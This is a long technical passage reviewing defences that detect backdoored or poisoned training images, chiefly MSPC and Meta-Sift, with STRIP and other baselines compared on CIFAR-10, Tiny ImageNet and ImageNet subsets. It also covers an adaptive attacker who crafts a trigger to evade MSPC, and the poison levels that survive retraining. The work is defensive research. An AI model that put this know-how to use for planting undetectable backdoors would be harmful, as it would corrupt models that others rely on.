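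The price of this simplicity is that step 2 treats m\*(w) as a constant, although the outer problem defines it as a function of w. To see what drops out, let each wᵢ vary continuously for a moment and write Φ for the outer sum. Its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i} = -\,\ell(x_i, m^*) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} (1 - w_j)\, \nabla_m \ell(x_j, m^*) \cdot \frac{\partial m^*}{\partial w_i}.$$

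The sign rule uses only the part before the plus sign. The remaining sum describes how flagging image i alters the mask, and how the altered mask changes the scores of all the images still presumed clean. For example, a clean image that enters the suspect set pulls the mask towards its own object, which may raise the scores of similar clean images. Step 2 ignores this effect. The effect of one image is tiny, because its weight in the inner problem is 1/50,000, but the first round flags thousands of images at once.

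*A Hypergradient Approach to Robust Regression without Correspondence* (2020), which covers regression when the pairing between inputs and outputs is lost, makes the same criticism of alternating minimisation, that from a bi-level point of view it uses an inexact gradient. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023), which Pal and colleagues cite for their formulation, cites several algorithms that estimate the missing part of the gradient through implicit differentiation. Such an algorithm could not simply be added to MSPC, because the missing part contains the gradient of the score with respect to the mask. This gradient is zero almost everywhere, which is also why the score was unusable in the inner problem. The outer problem would need a smooth substitute for the score as well.

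Holding the inner solution constant also changes which problem the alternation solves. In the general form with a single loss L, the losses of the suspects and of the images presumed clean add up to a fixed total for any given μ. Minimising the sum over the presumed clean images is then the same as maximising the sum over the suspects, and the inner problem maximises that sum too. Both steps push up one quantity,

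$$J(w, \mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L(x_i, \mu),$$

so the alternation is really a search for a good pair of w and μ, with neither problem nested inside the other. In the four-image example, J is 1.4 for the correct split and 0.3 when image 3 is the only suspect. The joint version separates the two answers far more clearly than the outer sums of −1.6 and −1.5, but the alternation can still get stuck at the wrong one.

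With a single loss, J can never fall from one step to the next. MSPC lacks this guarantee because its inner step lowers a combination of KL divergence and mask size, and the new mask may give the suspects lower scores than the old one did. An image can therefore enter and leave the suspect set repeatedly, and the formulas don't ensure that the set ever stops changing. Pal and colleagues stop after four rounds whether or not it has. They call the alternation a compromise that made the problem much simpler and worked well enough in their experiments, which seems fair.

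### The first list of suspects

Every mask value starts at 1, so the first scores come from the plain scaling test with a shift of 0.1. Pal and colleagues report how that test performs without the shift at a cut-off of 0.5, which is the same majority vote. We can use their results to estimate how good the first list of suspects is.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, the plain test has a TPR of 0.569 and an FPR of 0.189, so it flags about 2,845 poisoned and 8,505 clean images. About 25% of the suspects are therefore poisoned, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. These figures are approximate because the shift changes the images and so presumably some of the predictions.

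The estimate also varies considerably between runs, with a standard deviation in TPR of 0.296 over three trials. About 14% of the suspects would be poisoned at one standard deviation below the average TPR, and about 34% at one above. The mask fitting therefore starts from lists of quite different quality, although the final TPR was 1.000 with a standard deviation of zero.

The same calculation for other attacks gives much worse lists:

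| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images in the dataset | Poisoned suspects | Clean suspects | Poisoned share of dataset | Poisoned share of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5,000 | 2,845 | 8,505 | 10% | 25% |
| WaNet | 5,000 | 2,195 | 8,325 | 10% | 21% |
| Blended | 5,000 | 635 | 8,235 | 10% | 7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 150 | 6 | 9,073 | 0.3% | 0.07% |

For the last two attacks, the plain test flags clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones, so the suspects contain a smaller share of poisoned images than a random sample would on average. MSPC still flagged 99.9% of the poisoned images for Blended and 90% for Adaptive-Blend.

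For Blended, the argument about shared pixels may be enough, because the 635 poisoned suspects all contain the same pattern and a mask that preserves part of it helps all of them. For Adaptive-Blend, six images out of 9,079 can hardly have shaped the mask. Even if the right 25 pixels lowered the divergence by 2 for each of the six, the average gain over the dataset would be 0.00024, and any λ above 0.00001 would outweigh it. The shift alone may make the first list much better than this estimate. The mask may also expose poisoned images without being fitted to the trigger at all, and the extreme case of an empty mask shows how that could happen.

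### When the mask shrinks to nothing

If the first round flags no images, every wᵢ is 0, so the divergence term disappears from the inner problem and only the penalty λ‖m‖₁ remains. This penalty is smallest when the mask is all zeros. Gradient descent may not reach that minimum in ten epochs, but the penalty and the weight decay both shrink the mask toward it, and no other term opposes them.

If the mask is all zeros, every masked image is black at every multiplier, so the model assigns them all to a single class, c. An image whose original prediction was c therefore agrees at all eleven multipliers and scores 1, while every other image scores −1. The next outer step then flags exactly the images whose original prediction was c.

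Which images become suspects depends on c. In the BadNets example, if black images go to a class other than the target label, the suspects are the roughly 4,400 clean images left in that class, and none of the poisoned ones. If c is the target label, the suspects are all 10,000 images in the target class, half of them poisoned. The TPR is then 100%, and the FPR is 5,000 out of 45,000, or 11%. The method has only identified the target class and has not distinguished between images within it, even though these rates would usually indicate a successful detector.

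Further rounds may not repair the mask. If the model assigns a black image to class c with high confidence, its output for black is already close to its output for the suspects, so the divergence is small. Keeping any pixel would then make the objective worse, and the mask stays at zero. This would be one of several states where the alternation can stop.

A very short list of suspects can have nearly the same effect as an empty one, because the inner problem divides by the number of training images rather than the number of suspects. With 11,350 suspects among 50,000 images, a pixel stays in the mask only if it lowers the suspects' average divergence by at least 4.4λ. With only 100 suspects, that threshold rises to 500λ.

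Class imbalance could produce such a list. Lin and colleagues found that when one class of MNIST was 200 times as large as the others, the plain scaling test flagged only 0.1% of poisoned images and 0.2% of clean ones. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it flagged 84% of clean images, which would make the list barely better than the full dataset. They tested SCALE-UP, not MSPC's first round, so the shift might change these figures too.

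On balanced data the first list is far from empty, and Pal and colleagues' published masks pick out the triggers, so a complete collapse is unlikely to explain their results. A partial collapse is harder to rule out. A mask that keeps only a small patch makes clean images almost entirely black, so the model may assign most of them to one class. Clean images that belong to that class would then keep their predictions and be flagged as poisoned. The false positive rate would therefore be at least about one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for a dataset with 200 classes. Pal and colleagues report rates of 10 to 17% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 to 0.6% on the two datasets with 200 classes.

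The close match suggests that most of the false positives may come from a single class. But a larger dataset might also have fewer false positives for other reasons, such as its higher-resolution images. Counting the false positives by class would settle the question. If most of them do come from one class, a defender who deleted the flagged images from CIFAR-10 would lose nearly all the clean examples of that class.

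## MSPC in experiments

Pal and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200 (their 200-class subset of ImageNet) and compared the images that MSPC flagged with the ones they had altered. They trained a ResNet-18 without data augmentation. In most experiments they poisoned 10% of the training set, and they repeated six of the CIFAR-10 attacks at 5%. For Adaptive-Blend they poisoned 0.3%, or 150 images. The results are averages over three runs.

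The CIFAR-10 tests also include Trojan, which builds its trigger by reverse-engineering the last layer of a network, and TUAP, a clean-label attack that adds the same faint pattern and a patch to images of the target class. That class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. If the 10% poison ratio refers to the whole training set for clean-label attacks too, the attacker altered every image in the class, and the detector only had to pick out one class.

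The experiments compared MSPC with four other methods: plain SPC, ABL, SD-FCT and STRIP. ABL ranks images by their training loss, because networks tend to learn triggers quickly. SD-FCT measures how much the network's internal features change when the defender rotates or distorts an image. STRIP performed best of the four.

### STRIP and the ranking results

STRIP, which blends each suspect image with other pictures, relies on a strong trigger still working at half strength, so that the model keeps choosing the target label with confidence. A clean image of a frog blended with a truck gives the model evidence for two classes. Pal and colleagues blended each image x with 100 clean images b₁ to b₁₀₀ at equal weight. The score is the average entropy of the class probabilities:

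$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{100} \sum_{j=1}^{100} \sum_{c} p_c^{(j)} \log p_c^{(j)}, \qquad p^{(j)} = F\left(\tfrac{1}{2} x + \tfrac{1}{2} b_j\right).$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, and probabilities of 0.5 each give 0.69. STRIP treats samples with low entropy as suspect. For CIFAR-10, it takes 100 passes through the dataset, without gradients, so it takes somewhat less compute than MSPC. But it needs clean images for the blending, and more clean images to set a threshold.

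These are the AUROC values on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MSPC | STRIP | ABL | SD-FCT | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.832 |
| Blended | 0.953 | 0.996 | 0.934 | 0.956 | 0.503 |
| Label-consistent | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.697 | 0.542 | 0.925 |
| TUAP | 0.928 | 0.986 | 0.772 | 0.692 | 0.813 |
| Trojan | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.769 |
| WaNet | 0.933 | 0.896 | 0.844 | 0.412 | 0.726 |
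| DFST | 0.575 | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.886 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.905 | 0.138 | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.721 | 0.656 |

MSPC has the best average, but STRIP beats it on six of the eight attacks. MSPC leads only because of Adaptive-Blend. Without that attack, STRIP averages 0.947 and MSPC 0.893. On these figures, a defender who has 100 clean images and expects an ordinary trigger would do better with STRIP. A defender without clean images can't use STRIP, but MSPC improves greatly on plain SPC for every attack except the label-consistent one, where SPC already did well.

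On Adaptive-Blend, all four competitors rank poisoned images below clean ones more often than not. Reversing STRIP's ranking would raise its score from 0.138 to 0.862, but the defender has no way of knowing that it needs reversing. When images were blended, the model's predictions were more uncertain for poisoned images than for clean ones, probably because the attack's partial triggers and correct labels weaken the link between trigger and target label.

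MSPC's one clear failure is against DFST. Its average AUROC was low, with a standard deviation of 0.175, so some runs may have been no better than chance. ABL and SD-FCT both did fairly well against DFST, so the attack does leave traces, but brightening the images does not reveal them. Pal and colleagues call this failure a potential limitation. They leave DFST out of their tables of TPR and FPR, so it is unclear how many of its images the zero threshold would catch.

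MSPC scored higher on the datasets with 200 classes. On Tiny ImageNet it scored 0.993 to 0.998, about the same as STRIP. On ImageNet200 it scored 0.998 against BadNets and 0.984 against Blended, while STRIP scored 0.868 and 0.992.

MSPC also worked on a different kind of network, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Pal and colleagues further trained a pretrained model on data poisoned with BadNets. MSPC's AUROC was 0.980 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.998 on the other two datasets, while plain SPC's was between 0.90 and 0.92.

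### How many flagged images are poisoned

With its threshold at zero, MSPC found at least 99% of the poisoned images in five of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks with reported rates. The exceptions were Adaptive-Blend, at 90%, and WaNet, at 88%. Converting TPR and FPR into numbers of images gives a less flattering picture:

| Dataset and attack | Poison ratio | TPR | FPR | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
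|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 10% | 1.000 | 0.156 | 5,000 | 7,020 | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 5% | 1.000 | 0.166 | 2,500 | 7,885 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 0.904 | 0.12 | 136 | 5,982 | 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 10% | 1.000 | 0.006 | 10,000 | 540 | 95% |

Someone checking the images flagged for Adaptive-Blend by hand would look at about 45 images for each poisoned one. On Tiny ImageNet, nearly all flagged images are poisoned, but that result depends partly on the 10% poisoning ratio. At 0.3%, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of about 33%. Stealthy attacks usually alter few images, so a 10% ratio makes the test easier.

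Halving the poison ratio from 10% to 5% also lowered the TPR for some attacks, from 0.999 to 0.831 for Blended and from 0.990 to 0.859 for TUAP. For WaNet, the TPR rose from 0.879 to 0.999. WaNet's average and standard deviation at 10% are consistent with two runs that detected nearly all the poisoned samples and one that detected about 64%, so one bad run probably accounts for the difference. With three runs per experiment, differences of this size between attacks do not mean much.

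### A missing class

To check how well detection removes the backdoor, Pal and colleagues deleted the flagged images and trained the network again, though they do not recommend this as a defence. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.52%. Accuracy on clean test images also fell, from 88.4% to 81.4%. After retraining, clean accuracy was 79.3% for Blended, 79.4% for WaNet and 79.6% for Trojan.

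Such a large loss of accuracy supports the suspicion that most of the false positives come from a single class. If they came evenly from all ten classes, each class would keep at least 84% of its clean images, and accuracy would probably fall by only a point or two. If they were concentrated in one class, the network could no longer recognise that class, and accuracy would fall by about a tenth, from 88.4% to 79.5%. Three of the four results are within 0.3 points of this figure. On a dataset with 200 classes, losing one class can lower accuracy by at most half a point, and there accuracy rose slightly or stayed the same.

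The AUROC values fit the same explanation. Suppose all poisoned images and the clean images of one class out of ten get the top score of 1. A random poisoned image then scores higher than 90% of clean images and ties with the rest. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.95. MSPC scored between 0.951 and 0.955 on four of the CIFAR-10 attacks. With 200 classes, the same calculation gives 0.9975, and MSPC scored 0.9976 to 0.9983 against BadNets and WaNet on the larger datasets. If this explanation is right, a stricter threshold would not help, because the false positives have the same score as the poisoned images.

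The missing class may often have been the target class. After retraining on the Trojan data, the attack success rate on the 9,000 test images outside the target class was 0.00%, with a standard deviation of zero. The target is class 1, which is cars in CIFAR-10's usual numbering. A network with 80% accuracy would normally mistake at least a few trucks for cars, so one that never does has probably had hardly any cars to learn from. For Blended and WaNet, the reported averages and standard deviations fit two runs at exactly zero and a third at about 12% for Blended and 99% for WaNet.

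If so, the low success rates after retraining are partly an artefact, because the network no longer classifies any image as a car. The FPR for Trojan doesn't quite fit this explanation. It was 0.102, or about 4,590 clean images, whereas the target class should contain 5,000 if the attacker poisoned images only from the other nine classes. If the attacker drew from all ten, the target class would have about 4,500 clean images left, which is close to the 4,590 flagged.

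This evidence is indirect, and the problem does not seem to affect every experiment. The vision transformer's AUROC of 0.980 on CIFAR-10 means that at most 4% of clean images can tie with the poisoned ones. Measuring accuracy by class after retraining would settle the question. A defender who finds almost every image of one class on the list should investigate before deleting anything, whether the cause is a real attack or a collapsed mask.

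### The poison that remains

Retraining failed to remove the Blended backdoor on ImageNet200. Although MSPC found 93.5% of the poisoned images and falsely flagged only 0.3% of the clean ones, retraining only reduced the attack success rate from 99.6% to 89%.

The missed images amount to only 0.7% of the remaining training set, but they all carry the same label. ImageNet classes have about 1,300 training images each, so the dataset has roughly 260,000 images, of which 26,000 are poisoned. Missing 6.5% of the poisoned images leaves about 1,700 of them in a class with about 1,300 clean ones, so more than half of the target class still contains the trigger.

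In general, if the poison ratio is γ and there are K classes of roughly equal size, the number of poisoned images left for each clean image in the target class is about

$$\gamma K (1 - \text{TPR}).$$

For ImageNet200 this ratio is 0.1 × 200 × 0.065 = 1.3. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, the same TPR would leave 0.065. To reach one poisoned image per hundred clean ones, the defender needs a TPR of 99% with ten classes and 99.95% with 200. MSPC therefore has a low FPR on the larger datasets, but the TPR requirement there is much stricter.

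On Tiny ImageNet, the TPR against Blended was 0.979, which leaves about 210 poisoned images beside 500 clean ones. The attack success rate after retraining averaged 32% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so the backdoor must have survived much better in some runs than in others. Against BadNets, where the TPR rounds to 1.000, the attack success rate was 0.14%. The bad WaNet run on CIFAR-10 would have left about 1,800 poisoned images, which explains its success rate near 99%.

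The formula does not account for how easily a network learns a particular trigger, and Narcissus needs far fewer images than the patterns that Xiang and colleagues tested. Pal and colleagues do not report retraining for Adaptive-Blend. Its 150 poisoned images were already enough for a working backdoor, and MSPC missed about 14 of them.

### An attacker who knows the method

A detector that works on standard attacks may fail against triggers designed to evade it. Pal and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows exactly how MSPC works and has one of its fitted masks. This attacker cannot interfere with training but can choose the trigger, and looks for one that makes poisoned images fail the masked scaling test, as clean images do.

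The new trigger evaded MSPC on the network and mask that the attacker had used to design it. The average score of triggered images dropped from 0.99 to −0.72, slightly below the −0.68 of clean images, and the backdoor still succeeded every time. But when the researchers poisoned 10% of a training set with the new trigger, trained a new network on it and ran MSPC from the beginning, the AUROC was 0.9546, about the same as for an ordinary patch.

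They suggest that several masks may fit equally well, so a trigger that evades one need not evade another, or that the trigger's ability to evade detection depends on the particular network. Both explanations seem plausible. The test is still fairly mild, because the attacker optimised the trigger once, without simulating the defender's retraining and refitting. DFST, an attack that was not designed to evade MSPC, lowered the AUROC far more.

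The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.3333 over three runs for the adaptive result, which is impossible. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so three runs averaging 0.9546 vary most when two score 1 and the third scores 0.8638, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.08. The reported value is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.0333 or 0.0033. The average may be correct, but the experiment is worth repeating.

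### Later reruns

Other groups have had less success with MSPC, including Hou and colleagues in their test on WaNet. Lin and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using a similar network. On balanced data, the TPR averaged 86% and the FPR 19%. For BadNets, the TPR was 92% and the FPR 23%, compared with 100% and 16% in the original experiments. The largest gap was for Trojan, where the TPR was 67% instead of 100%. For WaNet, the FPR was only 8%, below the 10% that a missing class would produce, so the mask probably did not collapse.

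One likely reason for the gap is data augmentation. Lin and colleagues trained with random crops and flips, which Pal and colleagues avoided because augmentation can weaken a backdoor. The backdoors in the rerun still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but a network trained on the trigger in many positions may respond to it differently when a mask covers most of the image.

STRIP did even worse in the rerun, with an average TPR of 57%. It caught 99% of the poisoned images for BadNets, but only 33% for Trojan, 13% for WaNet and none for Narcissus. For Adaptive-Blend, however, it caught 88% with an FPR of 21%. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.70, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.138 in the original comparison. The two groups must have used quite different versions of the attack or of STRIP. MSPC's lead over STRIP came from Adaptive-Blend alone, so that lead is not very secure,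 although the rerun supports MSPC for other reasons.

Lin and colleagues also made one class larger than the other nine and used it as the target. For BadNets, the TPR and FPR in per cent were:

| Size of the large class relative to the others | MSPC | SCALE-UP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 92 / 23 | 100 / 19 | 99 / 10 |
| 2 | 88 / 45 | 96 / 44 | 90 / 19 |
| 10 | 90 / 17 | 96 / 84 | 63 / 20 |
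| 100 | 23 / 11 | 91 / 45 | 50 / 22 |
| 200 | 11 / 3 | 67 / 54 | 19 / 20 |

At a ratio of 200, SCALE-UP flags most of the poisoned images but also more than half of the clean ones, while MSPC flags hardly any images. A shortage of poisoned images could explain MSPC's low detection rate. When the other classes shrink to a hundredth of their size, CIFAR-10 has only 5,450 images left. At the 0.3% poison ratio used in several of the group's experiments, about 16 of these would be poisoned, which is probably too few to shape a shared mask.

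These numbers may not describe MSPC. Lin and colleagues say they used official code where it was available, but they describe MSPC as minimising the cross-entropy loss of clean samples while maximising the loss of poisoned ones. Cross-entropy needs labels, and MSPC does not use the training labels in its search. Their description fits Meta-Sift, a bi-level method for finding clean samples, and closely follows Pal and colleagues' wording for Meta-Sift. The mistake may be only in the text, in which case the results would still be valid.

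The main comparison in *SCR* (2026) tests a new detector alongside eight others on CIFAR-10 but does not include MSPC.

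## Meta-Sift: training on one part and testing on the other

Meta-Sift looks for a small set of training samples that are almost certainly clean, rather than trying to find all the poisoned ones. Zeng, Pan and colleagues designed it in *META-SIFT* (2022) to supply other defences with a base set. These defences often need 100 to 1,000 clean samples, according to Han, Atefi and colleagues in *SAGE* (2026), and one takes a fifth of the training set.

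In the CIFAR-10 example, a method needs only 1,000 of the 45,000 clean images to fill a base set, so it can keep only the images it ranks as safest. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add that poisoned samples take many forms while clean ones are fairly uniform. Random selection is still not enough, because 100 images drawn at random from the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset will all be clean only about once in 38,000 attempts.

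### How pure a base set must be

Zeng and colleagues began by mixing a few bad samples into the base sets of five existing defences:

| Defence | Base set | Bad samples | Measure | Result with a clean base set | Result with a contaminated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | 1 | TPR | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | 10 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 30 | ASR | 18.8% | 62.7% |
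| I-BAU | 1,000 | 8 | ASR | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | 100 | 20 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The frequency detector looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency spectrum, and one poisoned image made it useless. MNTD distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair backdoored models, and MW-Net trains a classifier on data with wrong labels. Without repair, the attack success rate was 97%, so eight bad samples removed most of I-BAU's benefit.

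Zeng and colleagues conclude that less than 1% poison is enough to ruin these defences, and Han and colleagues repeat this. The table supports a weaker claim. Only the I-BAU test used less than 1% poison, and MW-Net kept more than half of its accuracy gain over the no-defence baseline of 70% even when 20% of its base set had wrong labels.

The 3.11% may also be an unlucky case. In a later experiment in the same paper, the frequency detector used 100 images drawn at random from a dataset with 5% poison. About five of those would be poisoned, yet the detector still caught 45% of the BadNets images, compared with 89% when its base set was clean. Contamination lowers the detection rate, but how much seems to depend a good deal on which poisoned images are in the base set.

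### What inspectors miss

The obvious way to get a clean base set is to have people check the images. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack. Three people checked each set, and nobody saw more than one. They looked at each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean.

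The inspectors did well when the attacker had changed labels. They caught 92% of the images with only a wrong label and 89% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. When the attacker had changed only the image, they caught less than 14%, barely better than chance, since they also flagged about 9% of the clean images.

At these rates, about 818 of the 900 clean images in a base set would pass inspection. With a dirty-label attack, about 11 of the 100 poisoned images would also pass, leaving 1.3% poison among the accepted images. With an attack that alters only the image, 86 would pass, and the poison would fall only from 10% to 9.5%.

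CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people might notice more at a higher resolution. Three of the five image-only attacks were variants of Narcissus, which Zeng and Pan helped design. The result is therefore fairly narrow, but it covers the attacks that would most worry a careful defender.

A check thorough enough to confirm that some images are clean will probably also find some poisoned ones. SAGE, a detector by Han and colleagues, uses both, comparing every training image with a few verified examples of each kind. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test with three attacks that use no trigger. However, the defender needs some confirmed poisoned images to start from.

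Zeng and colleagues also tried five automatic criteria for picking clean images, and none was reliable. One selects the images closest to a typical member of each class, reconstructed from a trained network. Against Narcissus, all 100 images it picked from the target class were poisoned, probably because the trigger imitates that class.

### The splitting problem

Suppose an image of a frog with the patch added is labelled "car". A network trained only on clean images hasn't learned to link the patch to "car", so it recognises the frog and gives "car" a very low probability. The cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label, is therefore high. In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on clean images had an average loss of 0.001 on those images and 5.1 on the poisoned ones. A loss of 5.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%.

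Clean images that the network had not trained on would also have a loss above 0.001, but probably far below 5, since such a network classifies about 95% of test images correctly.

Zeng and colleagues turn this into a search for a subset B of the dataset D. They train a network on B, test it on everything else, and look for the B that makes the test go as badly as possible:

$$\max_{B} \sum_{i \notin B} L(\theta^*(B), z_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{j \in B} L(\theta, z_j),$$

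$$|B_1| = \dots = |B_K|, \qquad |B| \geq (1 - \varepsilon)\,|D|.$$

Here z is an image with its label, L is the cross-entropy loss, B₁ to B_K are the subsets of B belonging to each of the K classes, and ε is an upper limit on the poison ratio. This is a bi-level problem in the strict sense.

The inner variable θ is a whole model, whereas in MSPC it is a mask. Every candidate subset would require training the model again, which for ResNet-18 means about 11 million parameters. The formula does not describe a trigger, so the same search can find mislabeled images as well as backdoored ones, but it does not show what the trigger looks like.

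The constraints in the second line rule out two unwanted solutions. Cross-entropy is never negative, so leaving out more images can only add terms to the outer sum, and the size limit stops B from shrinking to a handful of images. A network trained only on frogs would also have a very large loss on the other nine classes, which the requirement of equal class sizes prevents.

The size limit also determines which part is clean. A network trained only on the poisoned images would do badly on the clean images, so the reversed split could score well too. Zeng and colleagues assume that poisoned images are in the minority and allow ε up to 0.5, so B must contain at least half of the data.

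Each image left out of B adds to the sum, so the best B will usually be close to its minimum size. In the CIFAR-10 example, B would contain about 25,000 images and leave out 20,000 clean ones along with the 5,000 poisoned ones. Even a perfect solution would therefore give the defender a clean subset but not show which of the remaining images are poisoned.

The argument that poisoned samples have high losses is weaker for clean-label attacks. An image of a dog with a faint Narcissus pattern still looks like a dog and is labelled "dog", so a network trained on clean images may classify it correctly with a low loss. Zeng and colleagues reply that every attack shifts the data away from the clean distribution. That may be true, but a shift that makes an image look more typical of its class would lower the loss.

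### From subsets to weights

Zeng and colleagues relax the choice of subset. Each sample gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 places it in B and 0 places it outside, the reverse of the indicator w in MSPC. They also avoid adjusting 50,000 weights separately by letting a small network S compute each weight from the sample's loss:

$$\max_{\psi} \sum_i (1 - v_i)\, L_i(\theta^*(\psi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i v_i\, L_i(\theta), \qquad v_i = S(L_i; \psi).$$

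With one hidden layer of 100 nodes, S has only 301 parameters, written ψ. The drawback is that two samples with the same loss always get the same weight, even if one is an image of a patched frog and the other is an image of a badly lit car.

This technique comes from research on training with wrong labels. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren et al., 2018) weights each training example by how closely its gradient agrees with the gradient on a small clean validation set. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie et al., 2019), listed as MW-Net in the earlier table, replaces the separate weights with a small network that computes each example's weight from its loss.

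Shu and colleagues found that the best weighting function depends on what is wrong with the data. Their network learned to give high-loss samples less weight when labels were wrong and more weight when some classes were rare. A high loss can therefore indicate either a wrong label or a rare class. Meta-Sift partly avoids confusing the two by comparing weights only within each class in its final selection.

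Both of these earlier methods start from clean samples, but Meta-Sift has to find them. Zeng and colleagues replace the clean validation set with the low-weight part of the suspect data and maximise the loss on it, whereas the earlier methods minimise the loss on clean data.

### One step of lookahead

Meta-Sift trains its classifier for one ordinary epoch, with every weight equal to 1. In a second epoch, it updates both networks on each batch of n samples.

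It begins with a virtual update, a trial step that shows where the classifier would go under the current weights:

$$\theta'(\psi) = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} S(L_j(\theta); \psi)\, \nabla L_j(\theta).$$

The learning rate α sets the step size. The trial parameters θ′ stand in for the fully trained θ\*, which would take many epochs to compute. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) calls this kind of substitute a one-step proxy.

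The meta-update then changes ψ to increase the outer objective at θ′. Changing ψ has a direct effect, because it alters the factors (1 − vᵢ), and an indirect one, because it alters θ′ and so the losses themselves. The chain rule gives the indirect effect on the loss of sample i:

$$\frac{\partial L_i(\theta')}{\partial \psi} = -\frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[\nabla L_i(\theta') \cdot \nabla L_j(\theta)\right] \frac{\partial S(L_j(\theta); \psi)}{\partial \psi}.$$

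The product in brackets is positive when a training step on sample j also lowers the loss on sample i. Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient is 2 for sample j and 3 for sample i, and α/n is 0.05. Raising the weight of j by 0.1 moves θ′ by −0.05 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.01, which changes the loss of i by 3 × −0.01 = −0.03. If the two gradients had opposite signs, the loss of i would rise by 0.03.

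Meta-Sift chooses weights that make the loss on the low-weight samples high, so it lowers the weight of any sample whose gradient points in a similar direction to theirs. Images with the same trigger and target label tend to push the network in the same direction, so once some of them have low weights, the weights of the others should tend to fall too. Unlike the alternation in MSPC, Meta-Sift accounts for this kind of effect, but only over one training step.

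The published formula for the meta-update probably has the wrong sign. The outer problem is a maximisation, but Zeng and colleagues describe the update as gradient descent on the same objective. Descent would raise the weights of high-loss samples, which is the opposite of what the method needs. *Q-Detection* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reuses the objective with a weight network trained by simulated quantum computing, and explicitly has the weights maximise it and the classifier minimise it.

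Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, found that calculating the indirect effect took more than 80% of the computation in MW-Net. Their method, FaMUS, trains small auxiliary networks to select which layers of the classifier to include in the calculation, and skips the others. It cut the time per training iteration from 933 to 284 milliseconds and slightly improved accuracy. Meta-Sift uses the same layer selection on the last few layers.

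Finally, in the actual update, the method returns to θ and takes a training step with the new weights, then moves on to the next batch.

The relaxed problem drops the size and balance constraints, which allows a useless solution in which every weight is 0. Any network then solves the inner problem, even one that gets every image wrong, so the outer sum can be arbitrarily large. Zeng and colleagues avoid this solution by starting with high weights and stopping after a single pass, before most of the weights have fallen, so stopping early does more than save time. They restore the class balance at the end by selecting the same number of samples from each class.

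### Several sifters and perturbed copies

A Sifter is one trained pair of classifier and weight network. The weights it gives to samples depend on the random order of the batches, so Zeng and colleagues train several Sifters, normally five, with different random seeds. Each Sifter scores its own copy of the dataset, with every image randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. Zeng and colleagues then average each sample's weights across the Sifters and keep the samples with the highest averages in each class.

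Zeng and colleagues measured how many samples Meta-Sift could select from CIFAR-10 before the first poisoned one, using BadNets at a poison ratio of 5%. One Sifter gave 1,550 clean samples, three gave 2,740, five gave 5,170 and ten gave 5,330, so there is little reason to train more than five. They list memory use as a limitation, because the method stores several copies of the data and several Sifters.

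The perturbations matter even more. Without them, the method found only 280 clean samples, too few for a base set of 1,000. Horizontal flips alone raised the count to 1,780, and cropping combined with blurring raised it to 4,990. Vertical flips alone reduced it to 150.

This may explain why Meta-Sift can treat a low loss after two epochs as a sign of a clean image, even though ABL treats a low early loss as a sign of poison. If the classifier has already learned the patch, a patched frog labelled "car" has a low loss and should get a high weight. But cropping or flipping the image can remove the patch or move it to a corner where the network has not learned to recognise it, and the loss then jumps. The loss on a real car should stay low after a flip because the image still shows a car.

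But perturbation alone is not enough. When Zeng and colleagues added it to the five simpler criteria, none could select more than 150 samples without including poisoned ones.

### Results with 1,000 samples

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues tested nine backdoor settings, two kinds of label flipping, and Poison Frogs, which makes the network misclassify one particular image. They ran Meta-Sift three times in each of these 12 settings, selecting 100 images from each class every time. None of the 1,000 images selected in each run was poisoned. The search took about 500 seconds on one graphics processor. Three of the five simpler criteria first need a fully trained network, and training it took 5,411 seconds.

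The results were equally clean on GTSRB, on the celebrity-face dataset PubFig, and on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues did not run the method on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once because of the computation required.

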